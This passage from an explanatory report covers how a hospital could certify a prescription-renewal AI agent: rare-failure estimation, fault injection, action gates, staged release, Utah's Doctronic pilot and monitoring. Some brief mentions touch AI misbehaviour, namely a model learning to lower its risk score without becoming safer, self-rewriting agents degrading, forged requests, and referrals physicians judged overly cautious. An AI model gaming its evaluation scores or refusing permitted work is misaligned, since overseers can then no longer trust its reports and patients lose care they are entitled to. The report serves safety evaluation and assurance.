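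Targeted sampling doesn't shorten the final test either. To show that the failure rate on the easy 99% of cases is at most 1 in 20,000, the hospital would need about 60,000 failure-free trials, twice as many as for the whole claim. Even that bound would be too loose in this example, because the hard cases already account for 0.8 of the one failure allowed per 10,000 cases. The failure rate on the rest would have to be below about 1 in 49,500, which would take some 148,000 failure-free trials to show.

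The hospital now has 40 failures that a pharmacist can read. If they have a common cause, the developer can fix it. If not, the hospital can send every hard case to a pharmacist, as long as a fixed rule can identify hard cases before the agent starts work. This would mean ten referrals a day and would lower the agent's overall failure rate to about 1 in 50,000. The agent's chance of passing the failure-free test would rise from 5% to 55%. Its chance of passing the longer test, which allows two errors, would be 87%.

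### Making an unlikely run likely

Some failures are rare because the agent seldom makes them on any given request, so choosing different requests won't help much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, dealt with this by altering the model. They added a fixed vector to its internal values as it ran, a technique called activation steering, which made harmful answers much more common. They then corrected for the alteration with the same kind of weight as before:

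> estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ k) × sum, over harmful answers, of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model)

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the altered model. If 20% of its answers are harmful, and those answers are on average 2,000 times less probable under the real model, the real model's rate of harmful answers is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

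Angell and colleagues also tested how misleading it can be to check only one answer per question. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most probable answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Wording also made a large difference. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

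The method needs access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents its model doesn't have. It also depends on a model judge, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Angell and colleagues give a formula for several turns but did not test it. In a long agent run, the probability ratio is a product over every token, so a few runs could easily dominate the average. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation. Any such test of the hospital's agent should therefore run in an environment that can't issue real prescriptions.

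### Injecting faults and searching for failures

Other failures wait for something to go wrong around the agent. Fault injection means causing such conditions on purpose, for example by dropping a message, freezing the records system halfway through an update or serving an out-of-date allergy list. It splits one very small probability into two that are easier to measure:

> failures from a fault = how often the fault occurs × how often the agent fails when it does

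Suppose the link to the pharmacy drops 1 message in 5,000, and after 30% of drops the agent marks the prescription as sent anyway. That alone produces an error on about 1 request in 17,000. Ten thousand random trials would include only about two drops, but if the tester drops 300 messages on purpose, about 90 errors appear in an afternoon. If the agent then handles 299 dropped messages without an error after the developer repairs it, the tester can conclude that it now fails after at most 1% of drops, so dropped messages cause at most 1 error in 500,000 requests.

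The first factor has to come from the hospital's own logs, and the injected faults have to reach the agent. In the Princeton study described earlier, most of them didn't, because software that retried failed calls absorbed them. Faults also have to be tested in combination, since the worst accident may happen only when two occur at once, and twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs.

Testers can also search for failing inputs. A program or a second model changes a request step by step, keeps the changes that bring the agent closer to an error, and stops when the agent fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why the results are hard to turn into a risk estimate. A search can find failures so unusual that they would never come up in use. It can also miss common ones because it explored the wrong kind of change or got stuck.

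When the hospital finds a failure this way, it should check how often the conditions that trigger it occur in real requests. For example, if the agent confuses two medicines whenever a request lists them on one line without a comma, someone should count such requests in last year's log. If there are 400, they form a new class of hard case. If there are none, someone who wants to trick the agent may still be able to exploit the failure. A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, however long it ran.

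### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that hadn't yet happened. They reasoned that each input has its own probability of producing a given bad output, and that this probability is informative even when every output seen so far was fine. They measured it for a small set of inputs and extrapolated from the ten highest values.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as that score rises, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. Extending the line gives the score that only one input in a million would exceed. The line also implies that the smallest −log p expected among the inputs shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

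Suppose the hospital measures 1,000 requests and finds that the riskiest one in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful error, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, the chance has gone from 1 in 10^4 to 1 in 10^3, so the exponent is three quarters of what it was. The forecast multiplies the exponent by three quarters again for each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

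| Requests handled | Chance of a harmful error on the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sizes tested, 72% were that accurate, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. These results are good for extrapolation, but if a forecast is too low by a factor of ten, an agent expected to meet the hospital's limit could make a harmful error every day.

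The forecast did worse in later tests by Schwarzer and Niekum, who applied it to prompts that users had typed into chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

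They trace the trouble to the assumptions that the tail stays straight out to the scale of deployment and that the test set includes the kinds of input that produce the highest scores. The second is more serious for a hospital. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. When common inputs are a poor guide to rare ones, no method of extrapolation can make up for that. The earlier tests may have gone better because Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for each substance from a single instruction, which made them fairly uniform. Renewals from dozens of clinics are less uniform, more like the chatbot prompts.

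Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts using their own estimates of p, but their test was easy. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. The deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and most requests must have had rewordings in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum address forecast errors by training the model until the forecast fits its behavior. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, with training designed to change the model as little as possible, the error fell by a factor of 3.2. The training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks, so it is mainly useful to someone who will have to make many forecasts later. They warn that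 a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

The hospital would have trouble even measuring p. Running each of 1,000 requests a hundred times would take 100,000 runs, and a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error would usually produce no errors in its hundred. Counting near misses, such as overdoses that the agent drafted and a later check blocked, would be more practical. A steep forecast is a reason to investigate before release, but a reassuring one shouldn't replace any of the 29,956 runs.

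### Limits outside the model

So far the methods have looked for failures. For the worst ones it is often cheaper to remove the agent's ability to cause them.

The hospital could give its agent a tool that writes any prescription and instruct it never to change a dose. Or it could provide a tool that takes only the number of an existing prescription and copies the medicine and dose from it. With the second tool, a misread decimal point can't cause a tenfold overdose, because the agent has nowhere to enter a dose. The agent can still renew a prescription that was wrong to begin with or has since become dangerous. But testers can now concentrate on the one kind of error that remains, issuing a renewal that should have gone to a pharmacist.

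The limit works only if the agent has no way around it, so testers have to check for workarounds. For example, if the agent also has a login for the records system, it may be able to write a prescription there.

### Checks before an action takes effect

Where the agent needs some freedom, ordinary software can check each action before it takes effect. Qi and colleagues list controls for use throughout an agent's cycle: input filters, plan verification, permission gates on actions, anomaly detection afterward and tamper-evident logs at every stage. For prescription renewals, the gate just before the pharmacy link is the most useful because the prescription is complete by then.

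Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) summarize several systems of this kind in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs, prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of tests with coding agents. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "verify the customer before changing the booking", and achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline tasks. ShieldAgent extracts its rules from policy documents and recovered 90.1% of them. A hospital that relied on automatic extraction at that rate would miss about one rule in ten, so pharmacists should write the list of rules or at least review it.

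Perfect conformance means only that the agent followed the rules somebody wrote down. If the gate compares each prescription with a table of maximum doses, an agent could issue two prescriptions for the same medicine that are each below the maximum but together exceed it. The gate would miss this unless it also added up the daily total. A gate also examines only the actions an agent takes, so it would miss an essential medicine that the agent forgot to prescribe. A separate program would have to look for requests still unanswered at the end of the day.

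Bensalem and colleagues also point out that a deterministic check is easy to audit and reproduce because it always gives the same verdict for the same input, but it can be wrong every time. The hospital should therefore measure how many harmful errors the gate lets through. If the agent alone makes one harmful error per 4,000 requests and the gate stops 60% of those errors, the rate falls to one per 10,000.

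### Proving that a check works

To prove that the gate limits doses, engineers first state the property exactly, for instance:

> for every renewal r: if the gate releases r, then the total daily dose of its medicine is at most the table's maximum

They then translate the program and the opposite of the property into logical constraints and give both to an SMT solver, software that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of constraints. If the solver finds such values, those values describe a renewal that breaks the rule, and the engineers fix the program. If it shows that none exist, the proof is complete. Agent-C uses the same kind of solver to enforce rules about order while the agent runs.

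The proof holds only if the table is correct, the pharmacy accepts prescriptions only from the gate, and the patient's record stays the same between the check and the release. It is also possible to prove that the agent follows a rule to open the allergy list before issuing a renewal, but this would show only that the agent opened the list. Testing is still needed to assess whether it understood what was there.

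VeriGuard writes and verifies a policy before deployment, then monitors the agent's actions against it. Bensalem and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero with little loss in completed tasks.

### Adding up several safeguards

A hospital that uses several safeguards will want a single figure for how reliable they are together. Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's safeguards into three layers, according to when the information each one needs becomes available. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the organization's policies. The second checks whether the system has been certified for current conditions. The third monitors the action as it happens. Each layer has a contract under which a guarantee holds with a stated probability if an assumption is met. One layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

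If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the three guarantees hold, then:

> probability that all hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

In other words, the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the three separate chances. If each layer fails on at most 1 request in 30,000, the whole system fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The layers don't have to be independent. An exact figure is also available if someone can measure how often each layer holds when the earlier ones have held:

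> probability that all hold = p₁ × (p₂ given 1) × (p₃ given 1 and 2)

The paper gives another lower bound, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the first bound. A certifier should not use it, because it effectively counts a failure of all three layers as a safe outcome. If all three layers fail on the same 1% of requests, the formula gives a lower bound of 100% safety, but the true figure is 99%. Layers that share one language model could well fail on the same requests.

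The valid bounds still rest on several assumptions. The first layer's assumption must be true, which in the paper means that the request comes from an authorized person. Each layer's guarantee must satisfy the next layer's assumption. If the first layer approves medicines by brand name and the dose table lists them by generic name, the two contracts have a gap between them that no probability accounts for. The model must also stay fixed, because a new version would require new estimates for every layer.

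Finally, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues consider this unsolved, because the steps of a run depend on one another, the layers may share a model, and conditions change over time. Dependence between steps is less of a problem for the hospital, which can treat a whole request as one trial and starts each request with an empty memory, but the other two problems remain.

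Testing each layer and adding up the failure rates can also take more runs than testing the whole system. Showing that each of three layers fails on at most 1 request in 30,000 takes 89,871 clean runs per layer, three times as many as the complete system needs. Separate testing is worthwhile when there is a proof for one layer, or when testers can run a layer by itself millions of times in an hour, as they can with a dose check.

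Bensalem and colleagues claim that every safe agent needs these three layers. Their case is reasonable for robots, which have to obey policy, recognize where they are and avoid collisions. A renewal agent doesn't move through physical space, so its third layer might be a single check at the moment of release.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

When a check fails or a request looks doubtful, the agent can abstain and pass the request to a pharmacist. How much this helps depends on how well the hospital chooses which requests to refer. In the earlier example, a fixed rule that refers the hard 1% removes 80% of the harmful errors with ten referrals a day, which take half an hour at three minutes each. Removing as many by referring requests at random would take 800 referrals a day, or 40 hours of work.

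An agent's own confidence can be a poor guide, as the near-random discrimination scores in the Princeton study showed. Another possible signal is agreement among repeated answers. Mouzouni's method uses it to guarantee formally that, with at least a chosen probability, the method either produces a set of answers that includes an acceptable one or flags that the right answer may be missing. The guarantee is weak for a system that often ranks a wrong answer first, because the method may have to flag every question on which all ten answers agreed. The hospital would then be sending pharmacists the requests on which its agent was most consistent.

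The pharmacists must have time in their working day for the requests the agent hands over. The claim allows 1 needless referral in 10 requests, which is already up to 100 a day, or five hours of work. If a fault in the records system made the agent refer everything, the pharmacists would receive 50 hours of work in one day and could not answer within the promised four hours. The hospital should decide in advance which requests go first and when to stop accepting new ones. Bensalem and colleagues note that, at the opposite extreme, a sufficiently cautious layer could be certified by blocking every action.

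### Checking every plan on Mars

A hospital could also check every renewal before release, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) checked the routes a language model planned for a Mars rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 meters on December 8, 2025 and 246 meters two days later. Claude, Anthropic's model, analyzed orbital images and slope data, then chose the waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables before sending them.

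The drivers also reviewed the routes themselves and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level images that Claude had not received showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Sand can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Between waypoints, Perseverance steers around obstacles with its AutoNav navigation system.

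The two drives provide almost no evidence about how often Claude plans a bad route. By the failure-free rule, two successes out of two rule out only failure rates above 78%. The engineers also changed the plans, so the successes reflect the combined work of the model, simulation, engineers and AutoNav. Before each drive, JPL needed evidence that the particular route was safe. It could get that by examining the route, without knowing Claude's failure rate.

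Certifying an agent means predicting the quality of outputs nobody has seen yet, which requires a failure rate, a task population and thousands of trials. Checking an output only establishes whether that output is right, so the result holds even if the agent has changed since last week. The check then has to be reliable, because the errors that get through equal the agent's errors multiplied by the share the check misses. As with the sand ripples, giving the reviewer information the agent didn't have can keep that share low. For example, a pharmacist who compares a renewal with the pharmacy's dispensing history will catch errors from a faulty patient record that they might repeat if they only reread the record.

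Checking everything suits work where the whole plan is complete before anything happens, there is time to study it, and there are few plans. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so operators have to plan each drive ahead anyway. JPL does not seem to have handed route planning over to the model permanently. Its later account, *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), from October, still describes waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth", with AutoNav in use for more than 90% of the distance driven.

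Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate Claude would halve their planning time. The hospital would save less if its pharmacists checked every renewal. Handling 1,000 renewals a day by hand takes them 50 hours at three minutes each, and checking that many would take 33 hours at two minutes each. The hospital could instead have software check every renewal and pharmacists review only the riskiest 5%, which would take them an hour and 40 minutes. The other 950 patients would depend on the automatic checks and the agent's certificate.

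## Releasing in stages and keeping the certificate valid

The hospital can have pharmacists check every renewal for a few weeks, but doing so permanently would use up much of the time the agent saves. A staged release uses those weeks to learn what the hospital can't learn from tests on last year's requests. The agent has to stay unchanged throughout the release. It first works on live requests without affecting anyone, then drafts renewals for a pharmacist to approve, then issues a small share by itself, and finally handles them all.

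### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent decides what to do with each live request. The hospital records the decision but doesn't use it, and a pharmacist handles the request as usual without seeing the agent's decision. In a month the agent works on 30,000 real cases, about as many as the failure-free rule requires.

The agent reads the patient's record live, so nobody has to reconstruct it for these cases. The cases also reflect the current mix of requests, including medicines that have come onto the market since last year. If the hospital later replays them on its copy of the records system, it gets 30,000 pairs of live and replayed runs for checking the simulator, though these cover only what the agent reads and decides.

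The pharmacists' decisions serve as a provisional answer key. If the agent disagrees with them on 5% of requests, a second pharmacist must settle 1,500 cases, which takes about 50 hours at two minutes each. Someone should also check a random sample of the cases where the agent and the first pharmacist agree, since the agent and a hurried pharmacist may both renew a dose that should have changed.

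Shadow running can't show the consequences of the agent's actions. When the agent tries to issue a prescription, the software returns a fake confirmation, and from then on the run is a simulation. If the agent asks a patient whether they still take a medicine, the patient never receives the question. If the agent writes a misleading note, it never enters the record, so it can't affect later renewals.

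### Approving each renewal

In the next stage, the agent's drafts take effect once a pharmacist approves them. Real patients now answer its questions, and real prescriptions go through the pharmacy link. A month of this stage takes about 1,000 hours of pharmacists' time, the same as grading the final test.

The number of patients harmed in this stage depends on both the agent and the pharmacist. To measure the agent's performance separately, the hospital has to keep each original draft and count every harmful error in it, including those the pharmacist corrected. The hospital can again plant errors in drafts for dummy patients to measure how many mistakes the pharmacists miss. For a random sample of real requests, pharmacists can also record their own decisions before seeing the agent's.

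### A limited share, then all of them

The hospital then lets the agent issue a small share of renewals without prior approval, and pharmacists review them later the same day. This is the first stage that shows how people behave when nobody checks the agent's renewals before they reach patients. For example, clinics may start sending it harder requests.

| Share released | Renewals a day | Failure rates ruled out by 30 clean days | Average time between harmful errors, for an agent exactly at the limit |
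|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Above 1 in 500 | 200 days |
| 25% | 250 | Above 1 in 2,500 | 40 days |
| 100% | 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 10 days |

A month at 5% is weak evidence about whether the agent meets the hospital's limit, but it keeps the damage small if the earlier tests missed something serious. An agent that really fails once in 100 renewals would make a harmful error every two days at this stage, compared with ten a day in full use.

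The hospital should choose the 5% by picking patients at random. If it starts with easy requests, the results won't carry over to the rest. The stage should also last longer than 90 days, so that patients come back and the agent has to work from records that include its own earlier renewals.

Only full use shows what happens at full volume, such as whether the pharmacists can keep up with referrals on the busiest day of the year. Before the first stage, the hospital should write down which results allow the agent to move forward and which send it back.

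### Utah's pilot

The nearest real equivalent is in Utah, where Doctronic began renewing prescriptions with an AI system in January 2026. The system covers about 190 common medicines and no controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases, none of which is a shadow phase. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal reaches the pharmacy. They review every decision afterward for the next 1,000 patients, and then 5–10% of renewals each month.

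News reports describe the plan differently. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second phase will sample only 10% of cases. The difference affects how much the reviews can prove, even if they find no harmful errors.

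| Reviews, all without a harmful error | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 250 (first phase) | Above 1.2% |
| 350 (first phase, then 10% of the next 1,000) | Above 0.85% |
| 1,250 (first two phases as in the agreement) | Above 0.24% |

Even the last figure is 24 times the hospital's limit. The agreement also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no numerical pass mark for any of them, so the system can reach the second phase by processing enough patients.

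In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

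A second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had not approved. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the AI, because the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's kidney function, the reviewer might not have known there was a problem.

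The reported results are percentages without a case count, so they don't support a bound on the failure rate. Suppose there were 250 cases. The AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and about 5 of those would have satisfied neither physician. The true share of such renewals could then be as high as 5.8%. Most would probably not be harmful errors, since a physician may reasonably want a blood test for a patient who turns out to be fine.

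The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good news about the AI's ordinary judgment, but it also means that physicians disagree with each other on about 9% of cases. One physician's verdict is therefore much too unreliable to measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

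After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, an outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

In April, the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase only. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

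In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. About a month later, seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### What ends a certificate's validity

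A certificate stops being valid when the configuration, the mix of requests or the conditions of use change in a way that could affect the failure rate.

Utah's pilot has already changed. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the heart rhythm drug flecainide from the list and having the AI ask about bleeding before every refill of three medicines that prevent blood clots. The state's slides show that one drug came off the list and that the process for certain others changed. These changes are sensible, but the early reviews tested the system before they were made.

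Doctronic may make a larger change. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. If the system also approved all the referrals that physicians called overly cautious, and no others, its approvals would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests. About one in nine approvals would then be of a kind it used to refer. In TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than the tool received at the start.

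The mix of requests can shift without any change to the software. The state's memorandum says that the safety of AI renewals "cannot be characterized with confidence", in part because patients choose whether to use the service. Early users may be healthier or more comfortable with computers than later ones. The hospital would face the same problem if it began with volunteers.

### A fault in the provider's servers

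Quality can also fall without an announced change. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. In one, starting on August 5, the company's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The model's name and version stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

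A contract that fixes the model version would not have prevented this. If the hospital's agent had used the affected model, 0.8% would have meant eight renewals a day. If the agent made a harmful error on 1 in 100 of those, it would make 0.8 more harmful errors per 10,000 requests, nearly doubling the rate for an agent at the limit.

To catch such faults, the hospital can rerun a few hundred old requests every night on the same servers that handle live requests, and compare the results with known good answers. At a fault rate of 0.8%, 299 reruns would have a 91% chance of including at least one affected request. The comparison would reveal the fault only if it changed the answer.

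### Agents that rewrite themselves

If an agent adapts while in use, its certificate stops being valid at the first update. *EVOGUARD* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite their own skill document after every task, based on that single run. On simulated household tasks, 42.2% of 1,137 rewrites scored lower than the version they came from, 50.0% scored higher and the rest tied.

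Some of that is noise from scoring on a limited set of tasks. The stronger evidence comes from tests in which bad rewrites were rejected. EvoGuard is a small trained model that compares the old and new documents and keeps the one it predicts will work better. Agents built on two small open models succeeded on 36.7% of tasks without a skill document, 45.5% when they adopted every rewrite, and 56.5% when EvoGuard chose which version to keep.

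Learning in live use therefore helped on average, even without any check. But performance on some tasks can fall even when the average rises. In one test with EvoGuard, an agent's success rate in one category was 50.0%, compared with 61.1% without a skill document. The hospital's agent might get better at most renewals and worse at those for blood thinners. EvoGuard also chose the worse document in 5% of comparisons between unfamiliar pairs. At 1,000 updates a day, that would mean about 50 wrong choices.

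Two copies of a self-updating agent can also end up performing differently, depending on which tasks they encounter. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from simulated trading, froze them at intervals and retested the same skill each time. After learning unrelated tasks, agents using SkillOpt, the refinement loop described earlier, lost more of an earlier skill than agents that never updated. The extra loss averaged 0.53 on the benchmark's score but was 5.20 in the worst tenth of cases, so almost all of it came from that tenth. Agents using the other eight methods lost less than those that never updated.

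The hospital would run only one such agent and could not know whether it would be in the worst tenth. None of the methods reliably revised a rule that had stopped being true, which would matter whenever a dosing guideline changed.

### How long monitoring takes to notice

Once the agent is in full use, the hospital has to watch for a rise in harmful errors. A standard sequential test, closely related to the betting method described earlier, keeps a running score that starts at 1:

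> after a harmful error, multiply the score by 2
>
> after any other request, multiply it by 0.9999
>
> raise the alarm when the score reaches 20

A day without harmful errors lowers the score by about 10%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If the rate doubles to 2 in 10,000 on the first day, the agent makes a harmful error every five days on average, and the score's logarithm rises by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 − 0.1, or 0.0386, a day. It has to rise by ln 20, or 3.0, to set off the alarm, which takes about 78 days and 16 harmful errors. The real average is a few days longer because the last error usually carries the score past 20. A tenfold rise in the error rate would set off the alarm in about six days.

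The longer the agent does well, the slower the test becomes at detecting a rise in errors. After a year at the limit, the score would typically be around 1 in 70,000, and the test would then take another year to detect a doubling of the error rate. Engineers avoid this by never letting the score fall below 1, a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It would detect the doubling after about 59 days and 12 errors on average. However, it would also raise a false alarm about every 22 months for an agent exactly at the limit, and far less often for one well below it.

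All these delays hold only if the hospital finds out about every harmful error. If pharmacists review only 10% of renewals, the 78-day delay grows to about 780 days, and at 5% to more than four years. The third phase in Utah would review 5–10%, enough to notice a serious breakdown but not a doubling of rare errors. The hospital can avoid most of this delay by having a model judge screen every renewal, as in the final test.

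More common events give earlier warning. If the agent's needless referrals rise from 8% to 10% of requests, a similar test designed for that change would detect it after about 1,200 requests, or little more than a day. The hospital can also track how often the dose check blocks a draft. Harmful errors can increase without changing either rate, so steady rates don't prove that the agent is still safe.

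### Which changes need a new test

The hospital should decide before release which changes call for which tests, and some regulators will approve such a plan in advance.

| Change | Test needed |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full |
| New wording in the instructions the agent reads for every request | Full |
| New tool or instruction that only some requests use | Partial, on those requests |
| New medicine or new kind of patient | Partial, on the new requests |
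| Familiar requests in different proportions | None if the earlier result leaves enough room |
| Fault in the provider's servers | Rerun old requests after the repair and review the affected renewals |
| The agent has changed its own memory or instructions | Restore the tested version, or full |

A full test requires at least another 29,956 clean runs. The new version can do them in shadow, receiving the same requests as the current version while the hospital uses only the current version's prescriptions. This tests the new version on fresh requests before any patient depends on it. Pharmacists don't have to check every prescription, because software can compare the two versions' output and send them the differences, along with a sample of the matches.

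A partial test is enough only if the original test showed a failure rate below the limit. Suppose the agent first completed 59,914 clean runs, which rule out failure rates above 1 in 20,000, half of what the hospital allows. The hospital then adds questions about bleeding that the agent reads only in the 3% of requests where the patient takes a blood thinner. Those requests can account for the other half of the allowed failures, so their failure rate can be at most 1 in 600, which 1,796 clean runs are enough to show.

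This works only if the agent's input for the other 97% is exactly the same as before. If the developer puts the new questions into the general instructions, with a note to ignore them for other patients, every request has a new input and the agent needs the full test.

The same margin also allows for changes in the mix of requests. If the failure rate within each kind of request stays the same, the overall rate can grow by no larger a factor than the share that grew the most. For example, if patients on many medicines go from 5% to 10% of requests, and no other kind more than doubles its share, the overall rate can at most double. An agent tested to 1 in 20,000 would still meet the limit, but one tested only to 1 in 10,000 might not.

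A certificate should also have an expiry date, in case the hospital has missed a gradual change. Utah's agreement, for example, lasts 12 months and allows one extension. The contract with the model's provider should require it to keep the old version available long enough for the hospital to test the replacement. Testing takes at least a month of shadow running, or two if the hospital wants a margin, plus time for the pharmacists to review the results.

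## Assembling the evidence for a certifier

By the end of its staged release, the hospital has test results, pharmacists' reviews, logs, a contract with the model's provider and a proof about the dose check. A certifier with all this evidence would still have to work out why it supports the claim that the agent stays within the limit of 1 harmful error in 10,000 requests. An assurance case sets out that reasoning. The best-known form is the safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

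The case consists of claims that could turn out to be false, evidence such as test reports, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A good case also records its known defeaters, the safety engineers' term for reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top-level claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, the acceptable risk and the "authority structure". The hospital's six-part claim covers most of this but doesn't specify who may change the agent or switch it off, so the file must include that information.

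### The hospital's file

Suppose the agent made no harmful errors on 30,300 sealed requests in the copy of the records system. It then spent 31 days drafting renewals for pharmacists to approve, and none of its 31,000 original drafts contained a harmful error. A model judge screened both sets of results, and pharmacists reviewed everything it flagged. The file might look like this (the results are invented).

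| Claim | Evidence | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent in use is the one tested | Annex A, contract fixing the model version, nightly reruns | Records |
| B. The sealed requests represent what clinics will send | Random draw from a full year's log, one request per patient | Sampling for last year, judgment for next year |
| C. In the copy, the agent makes harmful errors on at most 1 in 10,000 requests | 30,300 runs, none with a harmful error | Testing |
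| D. The graders catch at least 99% of harmful errors | All 299 planted errors caught | Testing, plus judgment that real errors are as easy to spot |
| E. The limit also holds in the hospital | 31,000 live drafts, none with a harmful error | Testing, plus judgment that one month is typical |
| F. The agent can't change a dose | Its tool has no field for a dose, and testers found no way around it | Design and inspection |
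| G. The conditions of use hold | Access settings, pharmacists' response times | Records, plus judgment about the busiest days |
| H. The definition of a harmful error is right | Two pharmacists counted the same failures in 50 records | Judgment |

Claims C and E overlap but have different weaknesses. The sealed test covers a whole year's mix of requests but relies on the copy behaving like the hospital. The month of live drafts uses the real pharmacy link but may not represent the whole year, since it could miss winter illnesses. If the copy does behave like the hospital or the month is representative, an agent that exceeds the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing both tests. But an agent that makes a harmful error on only 1 request in 100,000 would still fail at least one test about 45% of the time.

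A certifier can check how much depends on each judgment by assuming it's wrong. If the graders miss 38% of real errors instead of 1%, the sealed test still sets a limit, but a worse one: it rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300. If next year's requests differ from last year's in a way nobody foresaw, the certifier can't calculate any limit from this file.

The file should list that gap and at least two others. Clinics may start sending harder requests once the agent is fast. The log also contains few or no requests from people trying to trick the agent, so the 30,300 runs give almost no evidence about how it handles forged requests.

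### A worked case for a coding agent

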